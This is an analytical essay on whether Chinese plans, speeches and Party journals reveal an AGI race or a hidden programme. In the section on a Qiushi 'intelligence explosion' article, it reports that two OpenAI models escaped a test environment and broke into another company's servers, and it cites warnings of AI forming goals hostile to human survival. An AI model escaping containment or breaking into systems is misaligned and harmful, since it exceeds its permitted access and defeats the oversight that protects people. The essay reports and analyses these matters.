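| General-purpose and industry models | Promote (推动) |
| Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence | Encourage (鼓励) |
| General AI | Explore (探索) |
| Very large computing clusters | Study the case for building (论证) |

The plan also uses "explore" for proposals as varied as spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, longer funding periods for scientists and offshore computing facilities. Some of these would be easy to do within a year. Elsewhere the drafters used stronger wording, such as calling for faster exploration of AI-driven ways of doing science, but they did not do this for general AI. Schaefer suggests two explanations for the cautious wording. Beijing may not be convinced that making current models ever larger is the only route to more general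 AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute. A government could hold both views and still spend heavily on research.

For chips and the five other fields, the plan adds some of the measures of a national campaign: special arrangements for moving skilled people to important tasks, open competitions for contracts, rival teams working on the same problem, and prizes for results. The AGI clause includes none of these, although the same section does call for a new way of organizing research on algorithms, built around set tasks and cooperation across fields.

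Foreign reports sometimes blur the difference between AI and the six fields for which the plan promises "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech, for example, reported that China would use such measures to become a world leader in AI and quantum technology. The plan discusses those two technologies in a separate section, which calls for strategic planning and faster breakthroughs but does not repeat the phrase. The list of six fields ends with a word meaning "and so on", so AI isn't strictly excluded. The plan does use "extraordinary" for AI once, in a passage about quickly setting up university degree courses in AI and chips.

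It is also unclear what the measures will be. Schaefer found a clue in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school. An article there discussed new ways of thinking, organizing and making policy, and cited American and European chip subsidies as examples. But Schaefer noted that none of the documents from the March session explicitly called for massive new subsidies.

The chip campaign is weak evidence of AGI ambition. China would want its own chips for cars, phones and weapons even if nobody had thought of AGI, and machine tools and biomanufacturing are on the same list. Still, someone who believes that computing power will decide who reaches AGI could argue that the campaign is China's AGI policy, whatever the plan calls it. If it succeeded, it would remove one of the biggest obstacles facing Chinese laboratories.

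The plan uses "explore" for AGI but not, as Triolo states, for very large computing clusters. The Chinese verb for clusters is 论证, which means establishing whether a project is justified. The plan also uses it for the western route of China's north-south water transfer scheme and for an international research station on the moon. This is a normal step before an expensive project, and the clusters may well be found justified.

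Still, the wording is weaker than in the AI+ opinions of August 2025, which told officials to accelerate the construction of such clusters. The drafters may have softened it because local data centres stood half empty or because chips were in short supply. Either way, leaders who believed they were in an all-out race to AGI would be unlikely to weaken their language about the facilities used to train the largest models.

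### The brain-inspired system

The plan's strongest wording about general intelligence is the task to "build" a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". It has had much less attention than the AGI clause, and Schaefer, Costigan and Qian do not discuss it. The verb "build" and the item's place in a box of frontier research tasks make it a likelier candidate for central research money than the AGI clause, which is in the middle of a chapter.

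The box supports CSET's argument that the Chinese state is pursuing several routes to general AI, including some that American companies neglect, but it is limited as evidence. The phrase comes at the end of an entry mostly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, and the plan does not specify what the system should be able to do or set a deadline. The phrase could equally describe an attempt at a thinking machine or a computer with brain-like chips that handles several kinds of task. On balance, the item makes the dual-track reading more plausible, and it shows that the AGI clause was not the document's only reference to general intelligence.

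### The 2026 work report

According to Xinhua, the AI passage in the premier's 2026 work report calls for a wider AI+ initiative, faster adoption of smart devices and agents, and large-scale commercial use of AI in important sectors. Chorzempa noted that it also supports open-source AI communities. The passage does not mention AGI, and Costigan concluded from this that AGI is important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan.

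That is probably true of 2026. A report on one year's work would be an odd place for a distant research goal, so leaving out general AI is weak evidence about what the leaders want by 2030. But the report also covered industries that will take many years to develop, naming semiconductors, aerospace, biotechnology and the low-altitude economy (drones and small aircraft) as "pillar industries". The premier could have included general AI if the leadership had wanted local officials to start on it immediately.

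### Plans issued since March 2026

Five-Year Plans normally lead to more detailed plans for particular fields. CSET's *Translation Snapshot 14th Five Year Plan Spinoffs* collects several that followed the 14th. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the LessWrong post that raised the alarm about the AGI clause, predicted that more concrete policy documents would again appear within months. If those documents gave AGI funding, a target or a responsible ministry, that would show that officials had understood "explore" as an order.

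The State Council issued a detailed plan for education on 22 June. At the end of July, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government published a five-year plan for AI. The city aims for core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. The plan's headline goals also include breakthroughs in core technology, but its numerical targets are for industry and adoption.

On 26 August the industry ministry presented its priorities for the five-year period. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026) reports that officials talked about AI in factories, nearly 200 AI standards, ethics reviews and safer self-driving cars. The report does not mention AGI.

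The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the largest state research organization, would be a natural place for an AGI project. Its own plan, published on 28 September after two years of work, names AI as a priority, along with chips, quantum technology and fusion. The plan also proposes to bring scientists from different institutes together in large teams for major tasks, which is one way a state could concentrate its AGI research. But the account of the plan in *Science and Technology Daily* includes no AGI project, and it describes the AI chapter as being about using AI to change how scientists work. The academy will develop its "Panshi" foundation model for science, collections of scientific data, and "intelligent scientist" systems meant to carry out parts of the research process themselves.

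The science minister, Yin Hejun, held a press conference the next day. People's Daily Online's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) reported that China had spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan (about $582 billion) on research and development in 2025, including company spending. Xinhua's *기초연구·핵심기술 다진다...中 '15차 5개년' 과학기술 발전 로드맵 제시* (2026) reported that Yin named intelligent scientist systems as a priority for basic research, alongside fusion and synthetic biology, and promised more work on frontier technologies including AI and brain-computer interfaces. ChinaTechNews' *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026) added that the government would use its own spending to attract money from localities and companies. None of the three reports mentions an AGI budget, target or agency.

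Officials can support ambitious AI without calling it "AGI", as they did with intelligent scientist systems. Many technologists would see software that can do research as an important step toward AGI, particularly if it could also do research on AI, but the ministry and the academy presented it as a tool for chemists, physicists and biologists.

News reports of a press conference are a poor guide to what a ministry will fund. After the 2017 AI plan, the useful details came in calls for proposals, starting with the call for 2018. Calls under the 15th Five-Year Plan that name general AI could still come in 2027.

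## Speeches by leaders and articles in Party journals

Ministries can take months or years to turn a Five-Year Plan into detailed instructions, but China's leaders and the Party press comment on AI all the time. Area specialists read these comments alongside the plans. The press can explain a term that a plan leaves undefined, as the *People's Daily* did for general AI in 2023, and a speech can show which of a plan's hundreds of tasks the leaders care about. New terms also often appear first in speeches and articles. But there are so many of these texts, by writers of such different standing, that a reader can find a quotation to support almost any view of China's ambitions.

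A text might show that its author believes AGI is near, wants China to be first to build it, or worries about the risks. Wanting to be first doesn't follow from either of the other two, though readers often infer it from one of them. A government that expects AGI soon might try to win a race to it or to slow everyone down. One that fears losing control of AI has some reason not to hurry. A government can also want to lead the world in AI without expecting AGI at all.

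### Who stands behind each text

| Text | Whose view it gives | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout | The top leadership's, in wording it has approved | The direction officials should follow |
| Speech by Xi | Xi's, adapted to the audience | Priorities and tone, seldom specific measures |
| *Qiushi* article | Depends on the byline: Xi, a minister, a pen name or a scholar | Anything from the leader's own position to one contribution to a debate |
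| Signed *People's Daily* essay | The author's, with the editors' approval | What the Party is willing to print |
| Military newspaper column | The officers or scholars who wrote it | What the armed forces are discussing |

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Central Committee's journal of theory, is the easiest of these sources to misjudge because its authors vary so much. It prints Xi's speeches but also runs commentaries under pen names, and its website reposts essays from other newspapers. A citation of *Qiushi* without the byline omits most of what a specialist would want to know.

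A speech needs a similar check on its audience. Xi may stress openness to foreign guests and self-reliance to the Politburo, and mean both.

### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures to the leaders and Xi then gives his own remarks. Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that these sessions let Xi tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. Two sessions have dealt with AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. The fullest public account of each is a Xinhua report.

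| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools; scientists to enter "uncharted territory" | Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, as a condition of gaining the advantage |
| Self-reliance | Key technologies firmly in China's own hands | High-end chips and basic software; a Chinese-controlled system of hardware and software |
| Application | Use China's data and huge market to meet economic and social needs | An explicit emphasis on applications; AI to change how scientists work |
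| Risk | AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" | The same phrase, plus "unprecedented" risks and systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response |

Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory both times, so the leadership was interested in frontier research before ChatGPT and DeepSeek appeared. His remarks on self-reliance became more specific, and the American chip controls are an obvious reason.

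Specialists drew different conclusions from the 2025 session. Triolo thought the leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and summed up their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leaders expected to win through adoption "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". These views conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo's evidence is a passage about chips and software, and a country can fight hard for supremacy in those without aiming for AGI. The session is good evidence that the leaders wanted to lead in AI, or at least not to depend on others, but it doesn't show that they wanted to be first to AGI.

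It shows even less about whether the leaders thought AGI was near. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the report on the session never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older kind of machine-learning researcher who specialized in computer vision. But Toner also found no mention of generative AI or large language models. The report left out a technology that the leaders' own officials were licensing, so it could also have left out a discussion of AGI.

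Senior Chinese officials had heard of AGI by the autumn of 2018, when the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured to the legislature's Standing Committee, which is a different body from the Politburo. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal of AI". He also told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past slumps. His view of AGI as a legitimate aim but a poor short-term target is close to the cautious wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan more than seven years later. Tan also described general intelligence as the ability to draw inferences from one case to others, and the *People's Daily* described it in much the same way in 2023. The newspaper may therefore have been repeating a stock definition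 among Chinese scientists, prompted by the Politburo's use of the term.

The clearest change between the two sessions was in Xi's remarks on risk. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, found that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. Scott Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. But Xi gave no examples, so the paragraph could have been about censorship and data leaks as much as losing control of AI. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the dangers of the most advanced systems.

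### Two essays from early 2025

In February 2025, two months before the second session, Gao Wen published an essay on the move from "weak" AI, which handles particular tasks, to "strong" AI. Gao, a computer scientist at Peking University, had given the Politburo its AI lecture in 2018, so his choice of subject deserves more attention than most professors' would. It suggests that at least one scientist with access to the leaders thought the field was heading toward strong AI. But describing that move doesn't set a date for it or imply that one country must complete it before the others. The Politburo also left both terms out of its account of the April session.

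The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, had already gone much further. On 21 January 2025 it gave a full page to Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and designed the army's first large computer system for war games.

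Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They say it could speed up science itself and give attackers such an advantage that striking first would be the best defence. In their view, better intelligence might prevent some of the miscalculations that cause wars, but it might also make commanders overconfident. They ask whether an army could let AGI decide when to fire, since withholding that authority would weaken deterrence, and whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They end by urging readers to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

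The American translator, who published the article on LessWrong, points out that Rong and Hu spell the term out once in Chinese and then use the English letters "AGI". The translator takes this as a sign that they mean the transformative technology and not general-purpose software. The editor's note supports this reading by defining AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But Rong and Hu also call large language models "a representative form of AGI". This is a loose use of the term, since those models already exist, so the English letters don't fully settle what a Chinese author means.

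The article shows serious concern about risk and some fear of being second, but it is poor evidence that the army expects AGI soon. In an afterword, the editor warns that whenever people think they have completed 90% of the journey to general AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10%. The article appeared on page 7, in a long-running column on future warfare, and the translator found no sequel. Over the following year, Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems and using DeepSeek's models. Still, given Hu's position, it is hard to argue that nobody near the top of the Chinese state had thought about AGI as a strategic weapon.

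### Superintelligence in the *People's Daily*

On 9 January 2026, the *People's Daily* published a dialogue about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Its commentator Peng Fei questioned Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), describes AGI as an information-processing tool that "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence", and superintelligence as something that surpasses people in every respect and might develop a consciousness of its own.

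This definition of AGI is much closer to the usual English one than the newspaper's 2023 explanation was. It also appeared two months before the legislature adopted a plan containing the same Chinese term. It doesn't prove what the plan's drafters meant, because Zeng was not speaking for them, and *China Daily* added that the views were not necessarily its own. But an official who looked in the Party press for the latest meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* could now find it defined as human-level AI.

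Zeng took the prospect of superintelligence seriously and did not want China to race for it. In the *People's Daily* version, he warned against an arms race and doubted that training models on human feedback, the usual way of teaching them to behave, would work on a superintelligence. He would rather go slightly slower than risk leading humanity into a disaster from which it could never recover. Peng, the Party newspaper's commentator, said that some developed countries were moving at full speed.

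### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, called the speech Xi's biggest on AI yet. Xi opened with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire that gave the field its name, and Schneider's colleague Irene Zhang read this as a small olive branch to the United States. Xi strongly supported open-source AI and said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo.

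Xi asked how people should get along with machines once the machines begin to think. That is a striking question from a head of state, but it is not a forecast. He also asked about algorithms in decision-making, ethics and the gap between rich and poor countries. He was more definite about risk, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and saying that AI must always remain under human control. The monitoring, warning and response systems had already appeared in the report on the 2025 Politburo session, so Xi was repeating an established position to a much larger audience.

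The speech is ambiguous about whether China wants to be first. The symphony image suggests sharing, but Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected this warning with a long-standing Chinese narrative about what the country lost by missing earlier technological revolutions. That history may make China care a great deal about not being last, which is a weaker ambition than wanting to be first.

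Schneider advised people who had never read one of Xi's speeches to be careful with this one. It reminded him of Xi's 2017 Davos address, which presented China as open for business shortly before Beijing put economic pressure on South Korea. Zhang thought Xi was reinforcing the ideology and signalling the general path, not telling regulators what to do. Their colleagues disagreed about the passage on open source. Lily Ottinger thought Xi was reassuring developers who feared a crackdown, while Aqib Zakaria suspected he was warning companies that wanted to keep their models closed.

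Schneider and Zakaria both thought the leaders saw AI as a normal technology, like the internet, that a country should spread widely and keep secure. Their reading fits the speech well, though Schneider added that the leaders could change their minds quickly if a model frightened them.

### What the press made of the speech

Two days after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary, *Make the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), whose title comes from Xi's comparison of AI to a legendary fast horse. A month later the *People's Daily* published *Let the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Fast and Steadily*, an essay on the same comparison by Chen and Li (2026), two researchers from a provincial institute for the study of Xi's thought. Several of its sentences match the *Qiushi* commentary almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence even though it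 is a second official text.

In their *People's Daily* essay, Chen and Li describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest in which moving one step too slowly could leave a country at a disadvantage, and they want China to seize the commanding heights of frontier AI. Neither point appears in the earlier commentary. The essay does express a wish to be first, but Chen and Li are provincial researchers, and their winner-takes-all argument is about companies and users becoming locked into one country's technology, which doesn't require AGI.

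In August 2026, Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, published an essay on AGI in the *Guangming Daily*, a central newspaper for intellectuals. According to a digest of the essay, *Unswervingly Explore China's Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Tang (2026) called AGI the commanding height of future industry, admitted that China still trailed the world's best, and asked for stronger direction from the top. The title closely follows the 15th plan's clause on exploring development paths for general AI, which shows how an ambitious scientist can use a few words in a plan to ask for more. Tang also co-founded the AI company Zhipu, so his essay is better evidence of what Chinese developers want from the state than of what the state has decided.

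Official-looking articles can contradict each other, so not all of them can be read as policy. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?* (2026), published in June in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei insists that AI is a tool of production and not an independent mind, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. The journal had presented its essays as the views of invited scholars, for readers' reference. In August, the Party journal *Qunzhong* asked scholars to answer the four questions from Xi's speech. One of them, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, wrote in *Answering the Questions of the Times on AI Development* (2026) that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain, though it lacks creativity. Reading both essays as Party doctrine would imply that the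 Party changed its view of the nature of AI between June and August.

In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reported that he saw an immediate risk to political stability and the Party's hold on power. A serving minister's signed essay carries far more weight than a professor's, but Chen mainly feared what people might do with AI. That same week, China dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

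### The "intelligence explosion" article

Two months later, on about 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning of the kind that China had just dismissed. The article discussed an "intelligence explosion", which usually means AI systems improving themselves, or building better successors, faster and faster. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), the article warned that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

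Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It went beyond what *Qiushi* had printed in the summer. A July commentary under the pen name Wen Ping was titled *Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool* (2026). Later that month, Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Going Out of Control?* (2026), published on the journal's website, discussed two OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. It called loss of control a real risk, but it took its frightening predictions from foreigners such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and used the incident to criticize American regulation.

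Zeng's January dialogue is a partial precedent for the November warning. It appeared in the *People's Daily*, also a central Party publication, and a disaster from which humanity could never recover is about as serious as a threat to survival. But Zeng was speaking as a scientist in an interview. jacquesthibs attributes the November warning to *Qiushi*, not to Xi or any other leader. That gives it more weight than a guest's opinion, but without Xi's name on the article, a reader could still object that it was the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

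The objection is right about policy, since the article didn't call for AI development to slow down, a step Zeng had at least been willing to consider. But the article still has some significance, because editors of the Central Committee's own journal are unlikely to print a warning about human survival if they think the leaders would find it absurd. At a minimum, the idea had become respectable in a publication that officials read for guidance.

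*Qiushi*'s phrase, 智能爆发, needs to be read as carefully as the Chinese term for AGI. Some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could describe any sudden surge in what AI can do. Even if it means "intelligence explosion", the warning is about what could happen in one and doesn't predict one soon. The warning is evidence of concern about risk and of willingness to take very advanced AI seriously, but it expresses no wish to be first. Belief in an intelligence explosion could lead a government to seek an agreement with Washington rather than try to start one.

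The timing fits that second possibility. Three days after the article, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting added little detail. Diplomacy had already affected Beijing's vocabulary that autumn. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that when Trump began saying "super intelligence" instead of AI, the foreign ministry replied that it respected the term and attached importance to the change. Accepting another government's term out of politeness does not mean adopting its beliefs, and *Qiushi*'s editors may also have had the summit in mind.

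### When no plan repeats the new words

The article's mention of an intelligence explosion is worth noting even before a formal plan mentions one. Waiting for a formal plan would have misled readers about general AI. The Politburo used that term in 2023, and the AI+ opinions later left it out. A reader could reasonably have decided that it had been a passing response to ChatGPT, but it soon reappeared in the Five-Year Plan.

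Policy language can also appear in a plan before it appears in a leader's published remarks. In April 2025, Xi called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou traced similar mechanisms to ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025, though some observers had seen Xi's call as a new departure.

Other new terms do not spread. "AGI surprise strike" has not appeared in the central plans in the nearly two years since the *PLA Daily* article used it. The *Qiushi* article is only three weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether its phrase will spread. If it does, where it appears will matter more than how often. If regulators used it in rules for AI systems that improve themselves, that would show that the concern about risk had become policy. If the science ministry used it in a call for proposals to build such systems, that would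 be the first sign in these texts of an attempt to build them first.

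## Whether application wording could hide a frontier race

If China's leaders were secretly racing to AGI, they would want to keep the race out of their plans, speeches and journals, and the long passages about hospitals and factories could serve as cover. In his essay on the AI+ opinions, Sheehan reports that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official who specializes in technology competition, have questioned whether the focus on applications "might be a smoke screen for the CCP's actual focus on AGI". Sheehan finds the question reasonable. He thinks considerable resources could be going into a secret AGI programme and assumes that American intelligence agencies are watching for one.

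Gewirtz asked whether there was a smoke screen but did not report finding one. At about the same time, he told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing saw AI as "something to take advantage of here and now", according to a summary by Newsmax (2025). The two remarks are compatible, since a person can think Beijing is probably focused on applications and still want someone to check.

The concealment reading depends on four premises:

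1. China's leaders believe that AGI would be decisive.
2. They gain more by hiding the effort than by announcing it.
3. A secret effort can succeed in a system that usually mobilizes people through public signals.
4. The published documents would look much the same with or without a secret effort.

A hidden race becomes less likely if any of the first three is doubtful. The fourth makes a hidden race hard to disprove, but it also means the documents can't be evidence for one.

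### What the leaders believe about AGI

Technologists usually defend the first premise by reasoning from incentives. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He expected China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort to compete once they understood this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay on export controls that if China could not get enough chips, the United States and its allies might alone have the most powerful models. Even a temporary lead could then become lasting, he wrote, because AI would help to build better AI.

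Policy papers in Washington made similar assumptions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports the view that superintelligence could give its owner "an unmatched strategic advantage", and adds that this view could be right. SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt chairs, proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in its *AGI Memo* (2025) so that the United States could win the AGI competition. Two months later, Schmidt argued against a government-backed push of that kind.

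The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, presents the reasoning as a story. In the story, China's leader favours manufacturing and distrusts software companies until mid-2026, then commits fully to AI. The state pools the work of the country's AI companies and concentrates its chips in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station.

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predicted that China's leaders would recognize the importance of AGI later, not that China was already racing in secret. The concealment reading assumes that the leaders already understand what AGI would mean, and concludes that because no race is visible, it must be hidden. But the lack of a visible race could equally mean that the leaders don't share the technologists' beliefs.

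Chan thinks the documents probably don't hide a frontier race, and warns that Washington tends to project American attitudes onto Beijing. Chan considers the United States unusual, and China closer to most other countries in seeing AI as a powerful technology but not a fundamental break with history. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) calls the story of a US-China race powerful but misleading. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race is among American companies, which use the "spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies the risks of frontier AI at Cambridge and does not regard AGI as a fantasy.

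The history of the American belief gives the projection argument some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the idea that AGI was close and would bring lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. This is a belief about the technology, so someone could hold it without having read any Chinese documents.

Still, an inference can be a projection and be correct. Chan also observes that Chinese and American policymakers see similar stakes in quantum technology, fusion and space. A technologist could fairly ask why they would disagree about AI alone, and suspect that the disagreement is for show. Specialists can project too. Someone who watched Beijing treat the internet as a tool to spread through the economy may be slow to notice if it starts treating AI differently. The projection argument does show that the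 first premise needs evidence of what Chinese leaders themselves believe, which can't be inferred from American incentives.

That evidence is thin. *Qiushi* warned about an intelligence explosion in November, which suggests that people near the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but it did not say that the first country to build such AI would dominate the others. The two provincial researchers who described AI as a winner-takes-all contest in the *People's Daily* were far from the top leadership.

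Leaders who did think AGI was decisive would also have alternatives to secretly racing to build it. They could seek an agreement that slows both sides, or let the Americans work out how to build it and then follow. At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had recently hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works, and sometimes do better. Yao gave electric cars as an example.

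It makes sense for a country to follow rather than lead only if the leader's advantage does not last. CNAS (2026) considers the choices governments would face in several phases, from one where neither country has AGI to one where both do. If a country can still get AGI after its rival does, it has much less reason to run a costly secret race. Aschenbrenner and Amodei feared that the leader's advantage would become permanent before the follower caught up.

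Espionage would make it cheaper for China to follow the leading American laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Party has almost certainly penetrated all of them. If so, China has a hidden AI effort of a kind. But a country can steal another's models without having an AGI programme of its own, so evidence of theft should not count as evidence of a secret race unless something else connects the two.

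### What secrecy would gain

China depends on foreign chips, so it would benefit from keeping an AGI programme secret. Announcing one would give the United States a reason to tighten export controls and to start the crash AGI programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024.

A motive to hide a frontier race can explain away almost any reassuring statement. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science and technology commission, as promising that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that this is diplomatic rhetoric, meant to avoid alarming American policymakers. That could well be true, since governments choose their words for foreign audiences. But the believer has only explained why a racing government would say the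 same thing, and has no separate evidence that Ding was insincere.

The best objection to the second premise is that Chinese officials and institutions discuss AGI openly. The Politburo used the Chinese term in 2023, and the 15th plan uses it too. According to Chan, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, discussed AGI explicitly in a January 2026 research report. Chongqing has an Institute for General AI, and the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei has opened an AGI research centre. AEI reports that some delegates at the legislature's 2024 annual session cheered for an AGI "moonshot".

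Company heads are even less discreet. Alibaba's Eddie Wu gave a 25-minute presentation in 2025 on the path to AGI and then to superintelligence. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chan argues that a government trying to hide its interest in AGI would probably stop company heads from talking like this, which Beijing has the means to do.

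This is strong evidence against a policy of hiding the subject, but weaker evidence against hiding a programme, because a state can be open about an ambition and secretive about its progress. When China was developing nuclear weapons, it kept the test site and the timetable secret, but in 1963 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that China meant to have the most advanced weapons at almost any cost. Commercial talk about AGI could even help to conceal a state programme, since one more laboratory working on general AI would attract little attention.

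Researchers can also reveal a secret program by suddenly going quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. If leading Chinese researchers stopped publishing and company heads stopped mentioning AGI, that would be more suspicious than the application-heavy wording of a State Council plan. The open talk about AGI in November 2026 suggests that no such race is being hidden.

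Concealment also becomes riskier as diplomacy progresses. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In November they met again and, according to Trump, agreed on joint guardrails. If Washington discovered a secret AGI programme now, it would probably end those talks and impose new technology controls. A government might accept that risk if it were confident of success, but it would have less to gain if it expected to remain behind for years.

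### Running a programme without a public call

A secret race could not rely on public calls from the central government to mobilize local governments and private investors. Mayors would not set up AGI funds in response to an order that nobody had announced, and private investors would not know that they were supposed to follow.

But building a frontier model doesn't require thousands of local projects, and the leadership could give orders directly to a short list of companies and institutes. China has done this before, when the Mao-era "two bombs, one satellite" drive concentrated scientists in chosen institutions and produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Xi has talked about this kind of mobilization in the abstract, according to ChinaTalk, which found no sign in early 2025 that the leadership had applied it to AGI.

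The Soviet Union provides a closer precedent for hiding a large strategic effort behind talk of useful applications. In the 1970s, after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, it created Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people there worked on a secret weapons programme. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years later.

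The Biopreparat case shows that public wording cannot rule out a secret programme, but it does not show that one is likely. Biopreparat had advantages an AGI programme would lack. The Soviet state employed the scientists from the start, and equipment for growing bacteria was useful for both vaccines and weapons. China's best AI engineers mostly work for companies that compete for customers and release models for outsiders to examine. Moving many of them into secret work would slow those companies, and their former colleagues would notice they were gone. The state could leave them where they are and pay the companies quietly, but then more people would have to keep the secret.

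Secrecy also requires the state to give up much of what made Chinese AI strong, including rivalry between laboratories and the circulation of open models. The state might accept that loss to build a nuclear bomb, whose basic design physicists understood early on. But nobody knows for certain how to build AGI, so closing off outside ideas could do more harm.

Qian describes interest in AGI as spreading upward in China, from scientists short of computing power to the top policy circle, rather than being imposed by leaders as in a Manhattan Project. If that is right, Beijing may still decide to race one day, but the idea will have been public for years by then.

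### Overlooked is different from hidden

Some of the best evidence of Chinese interest in AGI comes from public sources. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a test in the city of embodied AI as a supplement to large models. AI scientists in Beijing had suggested this approach as a way to AGI as early as 2021, and there were plans to extend the work nationwide. CSET found that the test had attracted no attention outside China. The Chinese sources had been public all along, but a foreign reader who came across the test could easily think it had been kept secret.

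The Wuhan test was also an application and frontier research at once, so officials could honestly describe it as an application.

Those who argue most strongly that China has AGI ambitions don't rely on concealment either. CSET finds its evidence in published work, and Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, claims that the Party-state "now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". Their arguments would have to change to support the idea that Beijing is hiding its ambitions, because they think it has stated them openly.

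### How far a document should move anyone

The fourth premise is the most plausible. Beijing wants applications whether or not it has a secret AGI programme, so it would probably publish many of the same plans in either case. The simple calculation below shows what follows from this, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of what China is doing.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden race, and the State Council then publishes a plan devoted almost entirely to applications. Suppose also that the probability of such a text is 0.6 if there is a hidden race and 0.9 otherwise. It is lower under a hidden race because some of the leaders' urgency might show in the wording. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

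(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22%

Someone who starts at 80% should also become less confident:

(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.48 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 73%

Both readers have responded correctly to the same document, but the gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to just over 50.

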